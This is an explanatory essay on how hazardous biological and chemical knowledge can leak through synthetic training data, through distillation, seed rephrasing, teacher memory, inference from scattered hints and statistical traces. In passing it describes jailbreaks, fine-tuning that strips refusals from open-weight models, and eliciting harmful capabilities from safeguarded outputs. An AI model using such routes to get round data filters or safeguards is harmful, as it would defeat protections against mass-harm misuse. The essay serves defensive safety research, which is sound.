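# Leakage of hazardous knowledge through synthetic training data

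## Synthetic training text and the ways knowledge can leak through it

Synthetic training data is text that one language model, the teacher, generates and that developers use to train another, the student. Developers turned to such text because good human writing is in limited supply and generating text gives them much more control over what the student trains on.

That control has attracted people who worry about misuse. Hazardous knowledge here means information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, above all in biology and chemistry. The usual way to keep it from users is to train a finished model to refuse requests for it. A synthetic corpus could be a firmer safeguard if it kept the information out of the student's training altogether. But the teacher's own training data usually included that information, since most teachers trained on the open web. It can reach the student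 in several ways, only some of which a person reading the text would notice.

### How a model learns from text

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it puts out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training, a program runs existing text through the model and nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the loss

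$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Nobody enters facts into the model one by one. If the corpus often has "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is", the model can lower its loss by making "Canberra" likely after those words, and to a first approximation that is what its knowing the fact amounts to.

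Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a huge, general corpus. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, on a narrower dataset, often to turn the model into a usable assistant. Microsoft pretrained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 10 trillion tokens and used about 8 billion for supervised fine-tuning, less than a thousandth as many (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, *Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). With those proportions, most of what a model knows has to come from pretraining, though a determined developer can also add facts by fine-tuning.

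Text from a teacher model can enter during pretraining or later training. After supervised fine-tuning, Microsoft also trained Phi-4 on about 850,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with some of the answers taken from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer who vets only the pretraining corpus would miss such text.

### Imitating words and imitating probabilities

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. The idea dates to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Language models can be distilled in two ways, and later evidence about leakage depends on which one the experimenters used.

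A student can train on text the teacher wrote, just as it would on text from the web. The right answer at each position is then the one token the teacher wrote. Alternatively, the student can train on the teacher's output probabilities. It then has to match the probability the teacher gave every token in the vocabulary at each position, including those it did not write.

Suppose the developers have deleted every sentence that contains "Canberra", but the teacher's sentence "The capital of Australia is a planned city" remains. A student that trains on the words learns nothing from this sentence about which city is the capital. But just before writing "a", the teacher may have given "Canberra" a probability of, say, 60% and "a" only 5%. A student that trains on these probabilities picks up "Canberra" even though the sentence doesn't contain it.

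Training on a teacher's probabilities and training on its text are mathematically close. Let $q(w)$ be the teacher's probability for token $w$ at some position and $p(w)$ the student's. Training on probabilities lowers $-\sum_w q(w) \log p(w)$, while training on text lowers $-\log p(w)$ for the single token the teacher wrote. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to $q$, the text loss averages out to the probability loss, so the text is a noisy sample of the same information. The noise makes a large practical difference because a token with a probability of one in a million appears in the text only about once in a million such positions, and a filter can detect it when it does. The full list of probabilities includes that token every time, and no filter that reads text will find it there.

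Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and worked with probabilities, which they called soft targets. They divided the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature $T$ raises the small probabilities, which contain much of the information. For example, the teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a chance a thousand times smaller of being a 7. For a 2 in different handwriting, the order may be reversed, so these probabilities show which 2s look like 3s.

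An experiment by Hinton and colleagues closely resembles the leakage problem. They trained a large network to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples, then trained a smaller network on the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit, leaving out every image of a 3. The smaller network still read 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly (87%). Most of its errors came from one parameter that was much too low, its baseline tendency to answer "3". After the researchers raised it, the network read 98.6% of the threes correctly, but they chose the size of the correction using the test set, so the higher figure is inflated. The smaller network could learn about threes because the large network had been trained on them, and its soft targets for images of other digits contained information about what threes look like.

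This experiment is a laboratory stand-in that used image recognition with ten possible answers, a much simpler task than biology or chemistry. It shows that a student model trained on the teacher's probabilities can still learn a subject after every example of it has been removed from the student's training data. It is weaker evidence about plain text, which is what builders of synthetic corpora have mostly produced.

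### From Phi-1.5 to trillions of rephrased tokens

Microsoft's Phi models were an early test of how far training could rely on generated text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small coding model, on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A few months later, in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used much more generated text to train phi-1.5. They picked 20,000 topics and generated roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like passages about science, daily life and common sense. The only text in the corpus not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of code.

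Phi-1.5 did about as well on language tasks as models five times its size. It also beat a related model that Li and colleagues trained on filtered web text alone, by 73% to 60% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The team put samples of web text into the teacher model's prompts for variety, so even this nearly web-free corpus drew indirectly on web text.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, publicly attempted something similar with Cosmopedia, a corpus released in February 2024. *Hugging Face Releases World's Largest Open Synthetic Dataset* (Basheer, 2024) describes it as inspired by Phi-1.5. Hugging Face reports that the corpus contains 30 million samples and 25 billion tokens, made up of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by an open model called Mixtral. Much of the work went into avoiding near-duplicates. Hugging Face later advised varying the formats,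 the intended readers and the seeds. A seed is the source passage, topic or keyword that the teacher writes from.

Cosmopedia has not performed especially well as pretraining data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on a range of corpora. Training on Cosmopedia gave a score of 10.3 on their combined benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best web corpus.

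*It's All Training* (2026), the paper behind a newer fully synthetic corpus named SYNTH, notes that Microsoft brought curated web text back into its Phi models after Phi-1.5. Abdin and colleagues explain why Microsoft kept it. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text only, repeating each source more than 20 times, and compared it with Phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained partly on web pages. The synthetic-only model scored higher on most tests, by 12 points on one coding test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests general factual knowledge. When direct rewrites of web pages made up half of the training text, the deficit shrank to 7.7 points. The team also found that models trained without web text made up more facts.

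These scores are probably the most informative in the Phi literature for anyone who wants to keep knowledge out of a model. The student trained without web text had less factual knowledge. Adding rewrites of web pages to the training data removed about half of the shortfall, even though the data still included no original pages. The facts tested were trivia, and the scores don't show which ones the student regained, so applying this result to hazardous facts is an extrapolation.

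Microsoft's final training mix for Phi-4 was 40% synthetic tokens, 15% web rewrites, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code (some of it synthetic), and 10% acquired sources such as books and academic papers. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft also included the synthetic data in the 5-trillion-token corpus of a smaller model. If a synthetic corpus contains hazardous knowledge, reusing it in this way puts that knowledge into another model's training data.

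By 2026, synthetic data was a standard component of training, according to Niklaus and colleagues. They cite two trillion rephrased tokens in one corpus, Nemotron-CC, and hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in several recent models. Much of this text comes from rephrasing, in which a teacher model rewrites a given document. Phi-1.5 was closer to free generation, in which the teacher model writes from a topic or keyword and supplies the facts itself.

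Fully synthetic corpora remain the exception, partly because they can perform worse than a mixture of synthetic and web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and freely generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. With larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster. The question is still open, because SYNTH's developers report that their corpus gives better results than web text, but a developer who uses only synthetic data for safety may have to give up some performance.

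### The hope

Proponents of synthetic text were already arguing in 2024 that it could make models safer. Their argument is roughly that web text comes from many sources and nobody has read all of it, whereas developers design the pipeline that generates a synthetic corpus and can audit it, so they can keep information that enables misuse out of the training data entirely. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, only brings out capabilities the model already has, so it could not extract information the model never learned. An attacker could still train the information into the model, but would need to have plenty of it already, and so would gain very little.

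That last step seems too quick. Someone may have technical papers but not understand them, and a model trained on those papers could explain them. Still, collecting the papers and training a model on them is more work than writing a clever prompt, so even a partial success would be worth something. The bigger assumption is that controlling the pipeline means controlling everything it passes on, and the digit experiment is a small counterexample.

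In August 2025 the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, made a related argument about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can repair a model that stays on its own servers. It cannot recall one that it has released, and thousands of people will try to fine-tune the safeguards away. Synthetic text helps, in his view, because the company controls what goes in. It can generate as many examples of polite refusal as it likes, and a model that never reads anything nasty should never learn to behave nastily. (He adds that this is the goal, without claiming that it always works.)

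Goedecke was writing about gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI had just released. He guessed that OpenAI had trained them on a "heavily filtered or synthetic dataset" like Phi's. He said he had no inside knowledge, but he pointed out that Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi work, had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI in late 2024, and that gpt-oss did well on many benchmarks but poorly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Phi-4 has a similar profile, with a SimpleQA score of 3.0 against 39.4 for GPT-4o.

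The evidence supports part of the guess. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists Bubeck and Yuanzhi Li, who both co-wrote Phi papers, as contributors. OpenAI also describes there a corpus of trillions of tokens, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, from which it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. This supports the claim that the data was heavily filtered, but OpenAI does not mention synthetic data in the model card. The models' poor factual recall does not show that they trained on synthetic data either, since small models tend to recall facts poorly whatever they trained on, and OpenAI attributes the smaller model's lag on knowledge-heavy tests to its size. Goedecke also describes the Phi models as trained exclusively on synthetic data, which was nearly true of Phi-1.5 but is wrong for Phi-4.

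### Knowledge and disposition

Goedecke's argument is mostly about a model's disposition, meaning what it prefers or tends to do, whereas the argument about jailbreaks is mostly about its knowledge, meaning what it can state or do when somebody gets it to try. The difference matters a great deal for leakage. A chess program that can play the Sicilian Defence but nearly always plays another opening differs from one with no record of the Sicilian, even if a casual opponent would never notice.

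Training a model on generated examples of refusal teaches it to decline requests but does not remove its hazardous knowledge. Goedecke worries that attackers could fine-tune the model to strip out the refusals. Of the two measures he recommends, only removing hazardous content could withstand this attack.

The Phi-1.5 team wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke toxic output and graded the answers by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34 of them, while Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B, both trained mainly on web text, failed on 54 and 50. Li and colleagues credit the textbook-like corpus for the improvement but concede that the model can still produce toxic output. This is decent evidence that a synthetic corpus can change what a model tends to say, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks any particular fact.

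According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests. It also tried to limit what the model knew by filtering the pretraining data and cutting the share of several biology-related datasets by about half. Refusal and ignorance are easy to confuse in a test, because a model scores zero either way, so OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before judging what it could do.

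### Five routes

Imagine that developers want to keep a student from ever learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Leakage can happen by five routes.

1. **The text states the fact.** A generated geography lesson contains the sentence "Australia's capital is Canberra".
2. **A seed carries it over.** The teacher rewrites a travel blog about a tour of the national parliament in Canberra, and the new version keeps the name of the city.
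3. **The teacher supplies it from memory.** The prompt asks only for an essay on planned cities, and the teacher brings in Australia's capital unasked.
4. **The student infers it from scattered hints.** One document puts the Australian parliament near Lake Burley Griffin, and another puts Lake Burley Griffin in Canberra.
5. **The text carries a statistical trace of the teacher.** A teacher with a fondness for owls writes lists of numbers, and a student that trains on the numbers becomes fond of owls.

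Plain statement overlaps with the two routes listed after it, since a stated fact usually comes from a seed or from the teacher's memory. Separating them is useful because they call for different remedies. A filter can delete a sentence that states the fact, but if the seeds keep introducing it, the filter has to catch it every time.

Carrying facts over from seeds is close to the whole purpose of rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues describe rephrasing as rewriting that preserves the information in a text while improving the presentation, and the TriviaQA scores for web rewrites fit that description. Abdin and colleagues noticed that minor errors in the source text could badly damage the synthetic documents derived from it, so small facts presumably survive the rewriting too.

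In free generation, hazardous knowledge can come from the teacher model itself. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, makes the same distinction between methods that rephrase existing pages and methods in which a large model creates the knowledge. Developers who use the latter can't tell from their list of seed topics what the teacher will add. Even if the list contains nothing hazardous, the teacher may add hazardous knowledge it learned in training.

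A student model may infer hazardous knowledge that no single training document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) is motivated by the worry that a developer might censor dangerous knowledge from the training data but leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. In one of its five tasks, a model worked out from its training data that an unnamed city was Paris, then used that fact to answer further questions, with no examples in the prompt and no written-out reasoning. In another, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. These are toy facts, and the hints were all consistent. A working laboratory procedure has many parts that would have to be combined correctly, so the results show that knowledge can leak this way but not how complex that knowledge can be. They are still evidence against relying on any filter that judges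 documents one at a time.

Statistical traces are the strangest of the five ways knowledge can leak. The example used owls instead of Canberra because the best-known cases, called subliminal learning, involve preferences and other dispositions. A fact about a city would be harder to transmit through a list of numbers. This difficulty largely disappears if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, because the training signal then contains the fact whether or not it is in the text, as the sentence about the planned city illustrates.

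## Deciding how much must be left out

Developers have to decide which knowledge the student should lack before they can close any of these routes. A narrow exclusion removes only explicit instructions for causing mass harm, while a broad one also removes the surrounding dual-use science, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. In the Canberra example, a narrow exclusion would drop every sentence that names Australia's capital, and a broad one would drop everything about Australian politics and geography.

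### What each boundary costs

Excluding only the hazardous instructions reduces the student model's usefulness very little, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a model that can recite them. But the surrounding material stays in the corpus, and the student can learn most of the background from it.

Broad exclusion removes knowledge that people need. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at helping with harmful biology tasks but also help people develop vaccines and treat infections. A student model that has never seen these papers is a worse assistant to doctors and biology students. They also point out that whether a text is harmful depends on the context. A question about weaknesses in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack could come from someone trying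 to fix them or someone planning an attack.

Filters can also remove things that nobody meant to exclude. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier compared ways of filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. All the filters based on word rules or trained classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Those filters targeted offensive content in ordinary text, so the result is not direct evidence about filtering scientific content. But it suggests developers should check what else their filters remove, and they will have more to check if the exclusion is broad.

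One compromise is to rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scored web text for harm with two classifiers and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. To avoid losing historical and scientific information, it then rewrote harmful documents to explain the potential harm. This makes sense when the problem is a document's tone or purpose, but if the problem is the fact itself, a rewrite that preserves the fact leaves it in the training data.

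Builders of a synthetic corpus can also choose the level of the text they commission. They could ask the teacher for a school-level account of how vaccines work and never ask for anything at research level, whereas a web filter can only keep or drop existing pages. This should make a broad exclusion less damaging, provided that the teacher stays at the level set in the prompt. OpenAI made a cruder compromise for gpt-oss, cutting back the biology data without dropping the subject.

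### Broad domains and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. The studies behind this claim support something slightly different from a broad boundary.

For broad domains, the report relies on a study that made open-weight models more resistant to harmful tampering. This is almost certainly *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered text related to biological threats out of non-synthetic pretraining data. For narrower behaviours, the report cites two other papers from 2025. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei and colleagues, is about specialised biology models, not general chatbots. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, states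 its main claim in its title.

So the cases being compared differ in the kind of model and in whether they concern knowledge or behaviour, as well as in breadth. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to draw a narrow and a broad boundary around the same subject, train a model on each resulting version of the corpus, and compare what the two models can do.

The distinction between knowledge and behaviour may explain most of the pattern. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier attempts to filter out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with malicious prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers speculate that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request, so removing examples of such behaviour can't reliably prevent it. They expect filtering to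 work for technical procedures, which do require precise knowledge.

Other findings fit this explanation. A model can pick up a general disposition from a small and seemingly unrelated sample. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it came from the 19th century in general. Since such unrelated data can have this effect, a developer has little hope of finding every document that might encourage a bad disposition.

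The explanation is still a hypothesis. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call curating training data a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist tampering, but say nobody yet understands which types of capability it works for. Even if filtering works well on knowledge, a developer still has to know how much the student could work out from the data that remains.

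### Working out what the developers removed

Some earlier experiments had shown that models can act on facts from their training data without a reminder in the prompt. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text stating that Pangolin, a fictional chatbot, speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German, as *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts. But *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, gave the first clear demonstration with a fact that no training document stated.

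They call the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. Let $z$ be the hidden fact. They generate training documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from a process $\varphi_T(z)$, so that each one depends on $z$ but doesn't reveal it. The test questions come from a different process, $\varphi_E(z)$. They look nothing like the training documents, and a model can do well on them only if it has learned $z$.

In their best-known experiment, $z$ is the identity of a city.

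1. The researchers renamed Paris "City 50337". They gave similar code names to São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.
2. They compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer.
3. They turned the comparisons into short questions and answers. One gives the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 km, another gives the distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, and a third puts the city north of Kinshasa. They shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it, so that a model couldn't simply match it to a figure it had memorised.
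4. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 of these items, about 5,000 for each hidden city.
5. They asked the model which city the code stood for, which country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained none of the training items, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

A rough calculation shows how little each document reveals. Allowing for the random shift and the rounding, a distance of 11,800 km from Santiago places the city in a band about 500 km wide around the globe. The band covers nearly 4% of the Earth's surface, an area larger than Russia. Adding the distance from Sydney narrows this to a strip across north-western Europe that contains both London and Paris. With all 500 distances, the random errors mostly cancel out, and one could place the city to within about 20 km. A censor who checked the documents one at a time would find nothing to remove,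 even though together they identify Paris.

An ideal reasoner would combine them by Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) \propto p(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(d_i \mid z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of each city before any documents are seen, and each document multiplies it by how likely that document would be if the city were the right one. Training only adjusts the model's parameters to make the right distances more likely, without carrying out this calculation. But the model can already estimate how far Paris is from other places, and linking the new code name to Paris is probably an easier way to predict 500 distances than memorising them all.

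The results suggest that something like this happened. GPT-3.5 was off by 283 km on average when estimating distances to faraway cities that weren't in the training items, so it had done more than memorise a list. It named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about food, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, it put 57% probability on the right one of five options. GPT-4 did better, with an average distance error of about 180 km.

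The researchers also put up to 200 of the training items in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it, and it did no better than the baseline. The inference therefore seems to have happened during fine-tuning, where nobody could have read it.

The other four experiments used more abstract facts and gave mixed results.

| Hidden fact | Training evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How biased a coin is | One flip per document | From the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model gave its answers, the researchers could tell for 22 of 24 models whether the coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. But every model preferred the answer 0.8, and GPT-3.5 couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. |
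| An arithmetic function | One input and output at a time | GPT-3.5 wrote correct definitions for most simple functions, and for some with large constants, such as x + 883. It struggled with functions that multiply and then add. |
| A pair of functions with no names | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. |
| Variables set to 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables are odd or even | GPT-3.5 put 80% probability on the correct values on average. The team got similar results with Llama 3, an open-weight model. |

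The coin experiment is a good measure of how much evidence a model can combine. Telling a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document contained only one. The models were weak, however, at combining their inferences. When a question required GPT-3.5 to apply one hidden function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

### How far the city result carries over

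The researchers chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 failed on a less famous one. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. An ideal reasoner would have settled on Ankara given enough distances, but the model's prior $p(z)$ for Istanbul was too high for the evidence to overcome. Hazardous details are rare in ordinary text, so their priors are probably closer to Ankara's than to Paris's.

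A bigger limitation is that Paris appeared throughout GPT-3.5's pretraining data, and the prompt specified that the codes stood for real cities. The experiment therefore hid a label for something the model had already learned well. A student trained from scratch on a corpus without Paris would have no knowledge of the city to link to the code. It might learn roughly where City 50337 is, but it would not learn what people eat there.

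This is a reason to prefer a broad exclusion. A student that lacks only the final instructions still has all the concepts they connect, and may be able to infer the missing piece in a single step. If the surrounding science is missing too, the student has to reconstruct several things, each from weaker evidence, and then combine them. The experiments suggest that models are bad at this. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) provides similar evidence, since its full title adds "but only if they have lots of training data". In this kind of test, a model that knows who A's father is and who taught that man has to name the teacher of A's father without writing down the intermediate step.

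Much of the later research on this kind of inference is about models describing their own behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the risky option every time and found that, in some circumstances, the models would then describe themselves as risky. Other models, trained on insecure code, described the code they wrote as insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with *Connecting the Dots* as cases of a model inferring a common pattern from many observations. So the ability isn't limited to cities and coins. But a laboratory procedure, unlike a tendency to take risks, isn't a single, simple pattern that every training example illustrates.

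Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, because these would require much more complex reasoning. They were writing about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and developers have since built far more capable models. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave both models. The team warned against reading too much into this comparison, because the two models may differ in more than size, but the results don't suggest that the problem goes away as models improve.

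A narrow boundary can fail even if the student can't infer what was left out. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning on harmless scientific text from a frontier model improved other models' performance on hazardous chemistry tasks. If that holds for synthetic corpora, a reviewer could correctly approve every document and the student could still get better at hazardous tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from bringing out knowledge those models already had, and a student trained only on censored text would lack that knowledge. Even so, the finding suggests that excluding only the explicit instructions may not be enough.

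Broad exclusion also has a drawback, because it removes harmless chemistry that a chemistry student or a drug company wants from a model. There may be no point at which that chemistry stops being useful for harm. In that case, developers must choose how much scientific competence to give up for a given reduction in risk.

### Whether a model would rediscover it anyway

Some people who think about advanced AI expect even a broad, perfectly implemented exclusion to fail eventually. They argue that a sufficiently capable model can reason and keep learning, so it will rediscover whatever its developers left out. The developers could prevent that by making the model worse at reasoning and learning, but they probably won't, because those abilities make it valuable.

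Defenders of exclusion largely concede this for very capable future systems. They see exclusion as a stopgap against misuse that developers should combine with other safeguards. For example, a company could keep the model's parameters private and let people use the model only through a service the company controls.

The city experiment gives the objection some support. In it, a model much weaker than today's worked out a censored fact without reasoning in writing. Current models can reason at length in writing before they answer, so the experiment may well understate what they could infer.

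But good reasoning alone doesn't supply missing facts. Microsoft's synthetic-only model, for example, beat Phi-3-medium on most tests but did worse on trivia. A model can deduce that a city is Paris because distances constrain where it can be. It can't deduce that Australia's capital is called Canberra if it has never come across the name, because nothing else about Australia determines it. Hazardous science probably falls in between. General principles narrow the possibilities, but much practical knowledge comes from experiments, and a model with no laboratory has to get the results from text. If it can search the web, it may not need to rediscover anything, so developers also have to control what the finished model can read.

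The stopgap reply therefore works best for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the company can screen requests and answers, restrict web access, and withdraw the model if it turns out to contain too much hazardous knowledge. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say that several layers of safeguards may be necessary because each has limits, though they recommend no particular policy.

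With an open-weight model, most of those layers disappear. Anyone who downloads it can trivially switch off external safeguards such as content filters, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *Singapore Consensus*, and can alter the model however they like. Exclusion then has to provide most of the protection. It also has to remain effective for years, because people will later be able to use the model alongside better tools and stronger models. A developer who plans to release the weights therefore has more reason to accept the drawbacks of a broad exclusion than one who keeps the weights private.

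## Choosing the source documents and the way of generating from them

Once developers have decided what knowledge the student should lack, they need source documents without it and a way of generating text that doesn't bring it back. Methods range from rephrasing existing documents to free generation, in which the facts come from the teacher's memory. Developers who rephrase travel blogs can first search them for "Canberra" and discard the ones that mention it, but if they ask the teacher for essays on planned cities, they have nothing to search until the essays are written.

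### Two ways of using the same web page

Kang and colleagues tried both recipes on ordinary web pages, using the same 7-billion-parameter teacher from the company Mistral.

For rephrasing, the teacher was told to rewrite a page as either a Wikipedia-style article or a list of questions and answers, and to keep everything in the original. The published example is a shop's page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air entering a Porsche engine. Both versions kept the size advantage over the standard part (100%) and over rival products (35%), the model years, the two finishes and the two-week wait for one of them. A teacher can evidently pass on a detail without understanding it, since this one turned the shop's statement that the cooler "bolts in stock location" into a question about where to install the bolts.

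For the textbooks, the teacher model used a page to draft an outline for a ten-chapter book, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. Some facts from the page still passed into the outlines. In the published example, an outline about the Baltimore Orioles, a baseball team, names the stadium where the team trains. But anything a chapter adds to its outline came from what the model had learned in its own training.

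The seeds are therefore the main route for leakage in rephrasing. A hazardous detail in a source document will probably survive the rewriting, so developers have to catch it before the document reaches the teacher. The teacher's memory matters less, though a prompt that asks for a long article from a short page can lead the teacher to pad the article from memory. In free generation, the teacher's memory becomes the main concern and the seeds matter less. Either method can produce text that states a hazardous fact outright, contains scattered hints from which a student could infer one, or carries a statistical trace of the teacher. Rephrasing may well preserve more of the hints because it keeps so many small details.

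Developers have a reason to prefer rephrasing, since Kang and colleagues found that models trained on textbooks alone performed worse than models trained on rephrased pages alone. The best proportion of synthetic text to mix with web text settled at around 30% for rephrased pages. For textbooks, it was often below 5% with small models and small amounts of data, and rose with scale. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds did worse than pure web text.

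A developer who followed these results would use roughly 70% web text, which was unfiltered in this study, and so lose most of the control that makes synthetic text attractive for safety. The study also provides little direct evidence about leakage. Its main measure was the loss on human-written text such as books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and the team did no in-depth safety evaluation. Knowing facts helps a model predict such text, so some of the textbooks' disadvantage may come from facts the teacher left out. If so, part of the weakness of free generation as training data would be useful to a developer who wants to exclude knowledge. The loss can't show whether missing facts explain the disadvantage, or whether they are the facts a developer would want to exclude.

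### Textbooks written from retrieved sources

Some recipes combine source documents with the teacher's memory. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, generated 686,000 textbooks on more than 15,000 disciplines. They searched a pretraining corpus for passages on each discipline, grouped the passages by topic and had a model plan a table of contents. A teacher then wrote each section with ten extracts from the sources in its prompt. Human-written books made up 8% of one model's training data, and replacing them with these textbooks raised the model's average score on 28 benchmarks by 1.09 points. Simply rephrasing the same sources did no better than the original books.

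The researchers also removed the source extracts from the prompt, kept the table of contents, and had another language model grade the resulting books from 1 to 10. The overall score fell only from 9.38 to 9.21, and the score for factual accuracy fell by 0.32. This suggests that much of such a book could come from the teacher model's memory even when the sources are in the prompt. However, the grader gave its impression of quality without checking each sentence against a source, and the table of contents still reflected the sources.

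The prompt offers some protection because it forbids the teacher from inventing specific numbers, names or experimental conclusions. But it also tells the teacher to correct obvious transcription errors, which can require outside knowledge. The teacher is told never to mention its reference material, so the finished book doesn't show which sentences came from the sources. A developer could record which extracts the teacher used for each section, but would still have to compare them with the finished text to find what the teacher had added.

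In this study, Tao and colleagues also asked for plans aimed at high-school students, college students, practitioners and researchers, and had a model reject the poor ones. It rejected 24% of the high-school plans and about 3% of the others. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of simplifying university-level sources. A developer who wants school-level text should probably start from school-level sources instead of relying on the prompt to simplify harder ones.

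### How SYNTH's developers built their corpus

SYNTH is a useful case because its developers, a team led by the AI company PleIAs, trained student models from scratch on it alone. Most fine-tuning experiments start from a model that already knows a great deal, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the new data. According to *It's All Training*, the pipeline worked as follows.

1. The team chose about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteer editors had listed as vital. After early tests showed gaps, it added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry, for a total of 58,698. (It also used some 3,700 Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking, and 130 other documents.) From the 10,000 most important articles it took every section. From the other vital articles it took only the opening summary. All the seeds together came to about 80 million tokens.
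2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, wrote 133 million tokens of examples for the various tasks. The team fine-tuned smaller auxiliary models on these examples, starting from the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen3.
3. One auxiliary model wrote questions about the seeds, covering every segment 100 times. A program varied the kind of question, its difficulty, its language and the supposed reader, who could be an expert. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer.
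4. Another auxiliary model wrote the answers, together with reasoning. Its prompt contained the seed passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the seed collection.
5. Auxiliary models also produced arithmetic problems, translations, corrections, multiple-choice questions and creative writing. The prompts for creative writing set rules of form and style and didn't draw on the seeds.
6. The result was almost 80 billion tokens in about 78 million documents. The team trained four students on it, with between 56 million and 13 billion parameters. They had no fine-tuning or other later stage of training.

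This design makes the seeds much easier to inspect than the corpus. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 80 million tokens in about two working years, so a team of reviewers could finish in a few months. Reading the corpus at the same speed would take one person more than two thousand years. Careful review also matters more here than in an ordinary corpus, since any hazardous passage the reviewers miss may turn up in a hundred documents.

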